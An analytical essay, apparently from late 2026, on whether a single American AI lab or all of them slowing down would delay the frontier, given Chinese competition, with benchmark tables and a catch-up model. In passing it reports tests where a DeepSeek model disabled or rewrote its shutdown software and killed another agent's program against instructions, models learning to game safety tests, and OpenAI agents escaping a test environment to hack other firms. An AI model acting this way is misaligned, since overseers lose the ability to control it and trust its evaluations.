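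Rules on the most dangerous uses are largely voluntary. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to international ones.

Of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, SemiAnalysis found that only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and nine of those had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Few developers anywhere published such results in 2021, so the count would be more informative alongside an equivalent one for American companies.

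Government control is a separate worry from carelessness. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Someone who fears what Beijing would do with powerful AI has reason to prefer an American lab even if DeepSeek's safeguards were perfect. But a government can also restrain its companies, and American labs have military customers too. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

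### How much American labs differ from one another

The same index, published in July 2026, is the best available comparison of company practice. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | 2.01 | C |
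| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic scored 2.01 points more than xAI, the American developer of Grok, and xAI scored only 0.18 more than DeepSeek. Two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than xAI. On this scale, replacing Anthropic with xAI would be nearly as bad as replacing it with DeepSeek, so it would matter a great deal which American company took Anthropic's place.

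The scores partly measure openness, so a careful company that publishes nothing would score badly. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Its reviewers collected their evidence before DeepSeek published its risk policy. Moonshot, which has made some of the strongest Chinese models, isn't on the list.

Even the leaders have become less strict in some respects. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. But since then, OpenAI has paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as 刘 reports. Because these delays slow the companies' own work, they are better evidence of caution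 than a written policy.

On this evidence, a Chinese lab would probably be less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, especially about misuse, but not clearly less careful than every American lab.

### How the models behave on their own

Much of the fear about advanced AI is that a model might deceive people or resist control without being asked to. There is less evidence on this, and it does little to show whether Chinese models are worse.

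Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model was warned of an imminent shutdown and, in 39% of runs, disabled the software meant to carry it out. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Fangcun attributed such behaviour to a drive to finish the job. The model was still safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail.

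The provider's guardrails also made a large difference in tests by Concordia AI, another safety organisation. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without them and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

These numbers can't show whether DeepSeek's models are more dangerous than American ones unless both were given the same tests. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise them and may behave well only for that reason. V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that Fangcun was evaluating it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models almost never noticed tests at first, but within a few months noticed them nearly as often as American models.

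American labs publish more research on this problem, but they haven't solved it. In the July index, no company scored above D+ for its preparations against existential risks, and Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies got an F.

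## What would happen if one American lab stopped?

When a lab stops building, the next-best developer takes its place at the frontier. In late 2026 that developer would be American whichever lab stopped, because three American companies have better models than any known Chinese one. The delay would therefore depend much more on the gaps between the leading American labs than on how far China is behind them.

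### Who is next in line

In October 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between the three companies was less than three months of progress.

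If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped, the leading lab could well have been Chinese. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 157.3 points, about one more than xAI's best model and two more than Meta's, though those differences are within the margin of error.

Results are similar on GDPx, a newer and harder test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's best model. The top score would have been the same without Anthropic and about three points lower without OpenAI. Losing both would have cut it nearly in half. The top two models' scores are somewhat too low because their safety filters block some of the tasks.

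Which lab is next best also depends on the work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores GPT-6 Astra at 164 for software engineering and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics. If Anthropic had stopped building, programmers would therefore have lost more than mathematicians.

### A worked example from November 2026

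Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief* put its score at 174, five points above the previous record. Suppose Anthropic had stopped just before this release. At 14 points a year, OpenAI would have needed

$$\frac{174 - 169}{14} \approx 0.36 \text{ years}$$

to get from GPT-6 Astra's score to Fable 5.2's, or a little over four months.

OpenAI actually caught up in about a week. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, with roughly the same score. The four-month estimate was too long because it was based on OpenAI's last published model, when OpenAI had nearly finished the next one.

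The same calculation gives a much longer delay if every American lab stops. The highest Chinese score in Epoch AI's September data is Kimi K3's, which dates from July, so the table also allows for what may have changed since then.

| Best remaining model | Score | Points below 174 | Delay at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 5 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, as scored in September | 157.3 | 16.7 | 14 months |
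| A Chinese model that improved on Kimi K3 at 14 points a year from July to November | 161.8 | 12.2 | 10 months |
| The same model, if the whole scale has moved up by 3 points | 164.8 | 9.2 | 8 months |

The last row is there because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee wrote about it and 169 by October, and Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166. Scores from different months are only roughly comparable.

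Even the lowest Chinese figure is about twice the four-month estimate for OpenAI, and many times longer than the week OpenAI actually took. A Chinese lab might also have had a better model nearly ready, but that model would have needed to be a very large improvement to match Fable 5.2 in November.

The rate of 14 points a year may be out of date. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and the fitted line reaches only 168 in mid-November, six points below Fable 5.2. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. If he is right, five points of progress now take less than four months.

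### It matters which lab stops

One week in November is too little evidence. A better test is to remove one company at a time from the historical record and see how long the others took to match its models.

Between September 2024 and August 2026, 13 publicly released models set a new record in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. If Anthropic had released nothing and everyone else had done what they did, the record would have been the same until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 beat an OpenAI model by less than a point. Without Google, two records would have come two or three weeks later.

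OpenAI's absence would have made a bigger difference. The table shows how many days passed after each of OpenAI's ten records before another developer released a model that scored at least as high.

| OpenAI's record | Next American match | Days | First Chinese match | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | R1 | 130 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | Qwen3 Thinking | 220 |
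| o3, April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | GLM-5.1 | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | Kimi K3 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 | Kimi K3 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | None by September | Over 180 |
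| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | None by September | Over 130 |

Another American lab took a median of 108 days, or about three and a half months, to catch up. Chinese labs took a median of about seven months. The American figure is probably a little too high, because it doesn't count models that fell just short of a match. xAI's Grok 4, for example, came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. Counting misses of less than 0.3 points as matches lowers the median to three months.

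OpenAI used to be harder to replace. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. No later model up to June 2026 led for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. That median understates how hard the leading company is to replace, because OpenAI often beat its own record, but leads have still become shorter since 2023. A lab that stopped in 2023 could have delayed the frontier by most of a year.

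These figures are about single models. If a lab stopped for good, the average effect on the frontier can be estimated with some simple statistics. Suppose three equally good labs' best scores vary independently around a shared trend, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *σ* points. The best of three will on average be higher than the best of two by

$$\frac{3\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28\sigma$$

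If *σ* is three points, losing one lab lowers the frontier by about 0.85 points, or three weeks of progress. The labs are not really equal, so losing one that usually leads would lower the frontier more, as OpenAI's record suggests. But the delay wouldn't keep growing as long as the remaining labs improved as fast as before.

### Did R1 change the answer in January 2025?

R1 changed the answer only in terms of index scores, and only if the lab that stopped was OpenAI. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI's o1 led the index with 142.7 points. R1 was the best model from any other company, with 139.7. Google's reasoning model, released a day later, scored 136.2, and Anthropic's best scored 134.3.

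| If OpenAI had stopped in January 2025 | Best remaining score | Points below o1 | Delay at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without R1 | 136.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 months |
| With R1 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 months |

By this calculation, R1 cut the delay by three months. But R1 would have held first place for only five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Google then passed o1 in late March. DeepSeek's May update of R1 still scored slightly lower than o1, and no Chinese model passed o1 until July. The first replacement for o1 was therefore American, and it would have arrived in March even without R1, unless DeepSeek's published methods helped Google build it. Google already had a reasoning model, so it had been working on the technique.

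If Anthropic or Google had stopped that January, R1 would have made no difference to the frontier, because OpenAI was ahead of all three.

### Where the people, chips and customers go

If a lab stopped, its rivals would want its engineers, data centres and paying customers. The calculations so far leave this out, since they are based on everyone else carrying on as before.

The chips might matter most. Suppose three equal labs each have a third of the compute, and one stops and sells its share to the other two. Each of them then has 1.5 times as much as before. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, this is worth

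$$\frac{\log 1.5}{\log 4} \approx 0.29 \text{ years}$$

or three and a half months of progress. That is several times the three weeks lost by having one lab fewer, so the frontier could end up further ahead than if the lab had kept going. Three labs that train similar models repeat much of one another's work, and two labs with the same total compute would repeat less of it.

This is an extreme case. The buyers would need time to move their work onto the new chips, and the extra compute would help them only once. But a lab that wants to slow AI down should still care what happens to its data centres. If it keeps its chips and uses them for safety research or to serve its existing models, its rivals gain nothing from them.

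Staff are less predictable. Many engineers would take jobs at other labs, which would shorten the delay, but others might leave the field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Some of them might not want to continue the same work elsewhere. Axios also reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI.

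Customers who moved to the remaining labs would mostly shorten the delay, because their money would help those labs buy more chips. If the lab stopped training new models but kept selling its old ones, fewer customers would leave at first, and more would leave as rivals' models improved.

### Would rivals slow down or speed up?

No leading lab has ever stopped, so there is little direct evidence. Axios describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone might be safer if they all slowed down, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. If the labs are in one, OpenAI would race just as hard without Anthropic, and the sums above need no adjustment.

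But the labs may be racing mainly because they fear each other. In that case, one lab's exit could let the others relax. After Fable 5.2 came out, Google's October score was eight points below the record, or about seven months of progress at the long-run trend. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have used some of that lead to test its models for longer. Altman brought releases forward after R1, which shows that a new competitor can speed OpenAI up, so losing one could plausibly slow it down.

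According to Axios, OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies in July 2026. Anthropic was still competing with it at the time, so OpenAI evidently didn't need a rival to stop before it would slow down.

An exit could also intensify the race. Google would move from third place to second and might see a chance to win customers quickly. Investors might move their money from the lab that stopped to its competitors. On the other hand, Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. If a leading lab announced that the technology was too dangerous to keep developing, investors might withdraw from the whole industry, which would make it harder for every lab to pay for chips.

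These effects point in opposite directions, and I see no good way to estimate their size from the outside. They seem unlikely to cancel out, as they would have to for the simple calculation to be right.

### Models that outsiders can't see

Published scores can put the labs in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI led among released models from December 2025 until June 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February, beat both of the record scores OpenAI set that spring. Unless OpenAI had a better unreleased model, Anthropic was ahead for months before published scores showed it.

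Published scores understate the delay if the lab that stops has a hidden lead, and overstate it if a rival has a hidden model, as happened in November. OpenAI also had one in September. Days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. All the leading labs keep unreleased models, so the two errors partly cancel out, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

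### What a lab supplies besides models

A rival could match a lab's scores and still not replace everything it does. Amodei says that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that competitors would have to compete on safety. In September 2026 he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for other companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents.

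OpenAI might not have filled this role. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If Anthropic had closed, such rules would have had one fewer supporter, and OpenAI might have faced less pressure to accept them. However, OpenAI scored only slightly lower than Anthropic on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so its models would not necessarily be much more dangerous.

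Labs at the frontier also find out about dangers first. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. A lab without a frontier model could not have given that warning. But Anthropic had to build the dangerous capability to give it, and another lab that built it first might have given the same warning.

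Safety research is easier to separate from building. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a lab could stop training stronger models and still learn a lot from the ones it has. Its findings would gradually become less useful as other labs' models advanced.

Finally, Chinese labs would lose a model to copy, but this would delay them only a little, because they could switch to OpenAI's or Google's.

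### Where Chinese competition does matter

Chinese labs could take some of the departing lab's customers even if they could not replace it at the frontier. Their models are cheap, and anyone can download many of them. But Thompson (2026) argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the savings are smaller than they look. An open model spares a company the cost of developing its own, but somebody still has to pay for the chips to run it.

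Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer therefore saves nothing on output if K3 needs twice as many tokens to finish a job. Thompson reports that K3 uses so many more tokens than Sol that its price advantage disappears. In November, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models offered the best performance at almost every price, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did so only at very low prices.

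Quality matters too. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. None of the six could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards, but the best closed models came closer. So if Anthropic stopped, customers with simple, high-volume work might choose a Chinese model, while those with difficult work would probably go to OpenAI or Google.

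China has a larger effect on the politics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This argument needs an answer if the whole country is considering a pause, but it has little force against one company stopping, because America would still have its other labs.

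Amodei's essay blurs this distinction as well. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and presents this as part of the dilemma Anthropic has faced since it began. If Anthropic alone had stopped, OpenAI and Google would still have had the technology. That might be worse than having Anthropic there too, but for reasons that concern those companies and have little to do with China.

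The argument can still influence what a lab does. Executives who expect politicians to accuse them of helping China may keep building even if they know that another American lab would take their place.

### How much would one exit change?

The main evidence that one lab stopping would change little is how quickly American labs have matched each other. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best score within about a week in November 2026, and other American labs have usually matched OpenAI's within three or four months. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reasoned this way when he said that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition is weaker support than it seems. Its signatories say that slowing down alone would hurt any lab too much, but that doesn't show that the rest of the world would be unaffected.

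Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One lab's exit would probably add only a few weeks or months, and less if its chips went to rivals. That is why a company can take only the first of the three steps in his plan, admitting outside evaluators, on its own.

The case that an exit would change a lot depends on how close the danger is and how strongly the labs influence one another. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his essay, a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. If he is right, a three-month delay would equal a quarter to half of the time left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. With stakes this high, even a small reduction in risk is worth a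 lot.

Coxon thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that neither is acting responsibly. If each is pushing the other forward, one stopping could slow both. But his resignation doesn't depend on that prediction, because someone can refuse to take part in work they think is reckless even if a colleague will do it instead.

Amodei agrees with Coxon that Anthropic's presence matters, but thinks it makes things better. The race to the top he describes works only if rivals respond to what Anthropic does, and rivals that respond to its safety practices will presumably respond to its new models too. So Anthropic can't easily claim that it made OpenAI more careful and also that OpenAI would have moved just as fast without it.

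On capability alone, the evidence favours the first case. If Anthropic had stopped in late 2026, another American lab would probably have brought the frontier to the same level within a few months at most. Anthropic's effect on other labs' behaviour could be larger than its effect on capability, in either direction, and Chinese competition provides little evidence about which direction.

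## What would happen if all the American labs slowed down together?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all slowed down, their closest competitors would be Chinese, so China's lag would limit how far they could slow down before a Chinese lab caught up. That limit would be slightly more than today's lag of a few months, because a slowdown would also give Chinese labs fewer new American models to learn from.

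The American labs could also end a joint slowdown if a Chinese lab came too close, because they would still have their chips and staff. In effect they would be using their lead to make time for safety work, so it matters how quickly the lead would run out.

### What the labs and their staff have proposed

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies launched the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks such tools are essential because companies that don't trust one another need a way to show that they are keeping their promises. But the science is at an early stage, and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

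Amodei went further in September and proposed a three-step plan. AI companies in democratic countries would first let in outside evaluators. With their governments' help, they would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He does not want labs to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July.

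Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown. But Leicht points out that the companies haven't settled what they would limit, which could be their models' capabilities or the compute they use for research. He also warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to join. American labs have matched one another within a few months, which fits his warning.

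Some critics don't want the companies to be in charge at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Holding every lab to the same pace would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for governments to set the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

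*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a possible law. Under its most novel provision, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

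According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argues in his September essay that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. This assumes that Chinese labs would carry on at the same speed.

### How quickly would the gap close?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a forum post from 1 December, question that assumption. They want to know what the gap would become if American companies slowed down without a Chinese agreement. Their answer depends on how much of China's AI capability is homegrown, from its own compute, talent and data, and how much comes from America. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models to help with research. They think distillation deserves particular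 attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

A simple model makes their point more exact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured some of the numbers it needs.

Suppose American labs improve at a rate *g*, and Chinese labs would improve at a rate *h* using only their own resources. Chinese labs also learn from American models, and they learn more when those models are further ahead. If *G* is the gap in capability and *c* is the strength of this effect, then

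$$\text{Chinese rate of improvement} = h + cG$$

Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, so take the starting gap to be seven months of American progress, or 7*g*. If that gap is steady, both sides must be improving at the same rate, which gives *g* = *h* + 7*cg*. Now let *s* = *h*/*g*, the homegrown share of Chinese progress. Dividing by *g* and rearranging gives

$$c = \frac{1-s}{7}$$

If the American labs halt completely, only the Chinese labs are moving, and the gap shrinks at their rate:

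$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(h + cG)$$

Solving this with a starting gap of 7*g* gives

$$G(t) = \left(7g + \frac{h}{c}\right)e^{-ct} - \frac{h}{c}$$

The gap reaches zero when $e^{ct} = 1 + 7cg/h$. Since 7*cg* = *g* − *h*, the right-hand side is just *g*/*h*, or 1/*s*. The number of months Chinese labs need to catch up is therefore

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{c} = \frac{7\ln(1/s)}{1-s}$$

If the United States also cuts off everything Chinese labs get from America, the labs improve only at the rate *h*. At that rate, they take 7/*s* months to cover a distance of 7*g*.

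| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Months to catch up if American labs halt | Months if they halt and all American inputs stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 14.0 |
| 25% | 12.9 | 28.0 |

If all the American labs halted, Chinese labs would catch up in about 13 months, even if they had been getting three quarters of their progress from America, because they could keep learning from the models that already existed. Cutting off American inputs as well would more than double that time.

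The results are proportional to the starting gap. With a gap of five months and a homegrown share of 50%, the two figures would be 6.9 and 10 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests the lag could grow to as much as nine months under the new chip rules and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would raise the figures to 12.5 and 18 months.

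### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei proposes a slower pace, not a halt, and in this model the difference is large. Suppose American labs continue at a fraction *p* of their normal speed. The gap stops changing when the Chinese rate equals the new American rate, which happens at

$$G = \frac{7(p-s)}{1-s}$$

months of normal American progress. If half of Chinese progress is homegrown and American labs run at three-quarter speed, the gap settles at 3.5 months and no Chinese lab ever catches up. American labs stay ahead as long as they don't slow to less than the homegrown share of their usual speed.

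Two years at three-quarter speed would delay American progress by six months. If all Chinese progress were homegrown, this would cut the American lead from seven months to one, as Amodei's rule implies. If half were homegrown, the lead would be a little over four months, because Chinese labs would slow down too. The rule is therefore too strict if Chinese labs depend on American ones, but it is a sensible precaution when nobody knows how much they do.

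The share of Chinese progress that is homegrown hardly matters for short slowdowns. American labs that wanted to keep a three-month lead could halt for four months if all Chinese progress were homegrown, and for a little over five if only a quarter were. A halt of one or two months seems safe for that lead however much Chinese labs copy, provided the lead really is about seven months at the start.

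### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the benefit of copying fades steadily as the gap closes, which may not be true. A Chinese lab can use an American model to grade its own model's work until the two are almost equally good. If the benefit stayed at full strength until then, Chinese labs would keep their usual speed and catch up in seven months, whatever the homegrown share.

The model also treats chips the same way as ideas. A Chinese lab that rents American chips abroad keeps them when American research slows, so they count as the lab's own resources if the halt is the only change. They count as American only if the US government cuts off access to them. Even then, chips already in China would keep working, so the last column of the table describes a more complete cut-off than any government could arrange soon.

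Chinese labs might also respond to a halt by contributing more themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than hiring people, and that China has plenty of experts who could write training data instead. It also says that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, for which the distilled data is mostly a starting point. If Chinese labs raised their own contribution by half, the 9.7 months in the table would fall to 7.2, and the 14 months to 9.3.

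They might also respond in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which the country works to catch up on chips and expects to do best at applying AI. A country with that plan may not want to pay for a frontier model that nobody has built before, but it might change its plan if it saw a chance to lead.

AI's growing role in research is harder to account for. As Chinese models improved during a halt, they would help more in building their successors, so the last part of the gap could close fastest. But American labs may have recently made more progress in seven months than they did in the same amount of time in 2024, and a lab with fewer chips would take longer to make that progress.

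Finally, the model does not include the difference between the capabilities American labs have and those they release. mtslive suggests that the labs could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. Chinese labs would have less to copy, and America would keep its lead. But this would do little about the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environments, so delaying public releases would not have stopped them.

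### Can China be both a rival and a copyist?

mtslive points out that two common claims about China, that it will overtake America if America slows down and that it copies American models, seem to conflict. If Chinese labs can advance only by following American ones, they can't overtake labs that slow down.

Anthropic argues in *2028*, its May 2026 policy paper, that Chinese labs are close behind because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. It also warns that without tighter policies they could catch up with America and perhaps overtake it.

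A good reply is that Chinese labs can depend only partly on American progress. In the model, a Chinese lab that gets half its progress from America still catches up with a halted frontier in under ten months.

But someone who accepts this reply can't fully believe both that an American slowdown would hand China the lead and that stopping distillation would greatly slow China. If only a quarter of Chinese progress is homegrown, American labs could halt for five months and still be three months ahead. If nearly all of it is homegrown, China is a serious reason not to slow down much, but stopping distillation would achieve little.

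Amodei's position is more consistent than the slogan that America can't slow down because of China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers the China objection by saying that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chip controls to help hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, but criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence while trying to improve the industry's standards.

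### Building a lead and spending it

Anthropic's May paper on how to gain a lead describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes on chips and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China doesn't match a major American advance from that year until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Washington has done too little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has used them more quickly across its economy and armed forces.

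Anthropic argues that a close race would also make AI less safe. Companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would reduce that pressure, but companies might not use the time for safety, since American labs would still be competing with each other.

The model gives a rough idea of how long such a lead would take to build. If America cut off all its inputs and its labs kept working at full speed, a seven-month lead would grow by 1 − *s* months each month.

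| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Months to build a 12-month lead | Months to build a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 68 |
| 50% | 10 | 34 |
| 25% | 7 | 23 |

A 12-month lead by 2028 looks possible if at least half of Chinese progress comes from America. A 24-month lead would require Chinese labs to depend on America much more than that, and an almost perfect cut-off starting now.

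American labs could slow down together and still extend their lead if American inputs were cut off. With a homegrown share of 25%, their lead would grow even if they ran at half speed. With a share of 50%, it would stay the same. This is the strongest argument for combining export controls with pacing, as Amodei does.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks people pay too much attention to the lead in months. He estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) if both labs had equally good models.

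If he is right, a Chinese lab that drew level would not necessarily stay level. An American lab could match its research speed with less than a third of its own compute, keep the rest for safety work and customers, and pull ahead again when it wanted to. In Parrack's example, China spends half its compute on research and America matches that amount. America then has 17 times as much left over for running AI systems. (If three American labs each matched it separately, the figure would be 15.)

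He also argues that pacing might barely slow development. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is plausible for small slowdowns, but it can't be true of large ones.

Parrack's case depends on America keeping its compute advantage, and he considers what would happen if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips and America couldn't. He also worries that a foreign government could erase most of the lead overnight by stealing an American model's weights, and he doesn't think the labs are on course to protect themselves against a state. In the catch-up model, such a theft would immediately reduce the gap to zero, so the labs would have to use part of the time gained from a slowdown to improve their security.

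### How much does the lead matter?

Some critics reject a slowdown of any size. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (UnHerd, 2026), Leavy endorses President Trump's response to Amodei that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy thinks there are two ways to win, publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both.

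The point about open weights has some merit. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developers would find it hard to publish a model's weights if a rule required them to be able to withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. But the government could avoid this problem by slowing research without controlling releases. The claim about superintelligence depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A two-month delay would not by itself put a lab that is five or six months behind in the lead.

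In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In remarks quoted by Bauschard, he expects Chinese projects to run the risks of losing control of their AI that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

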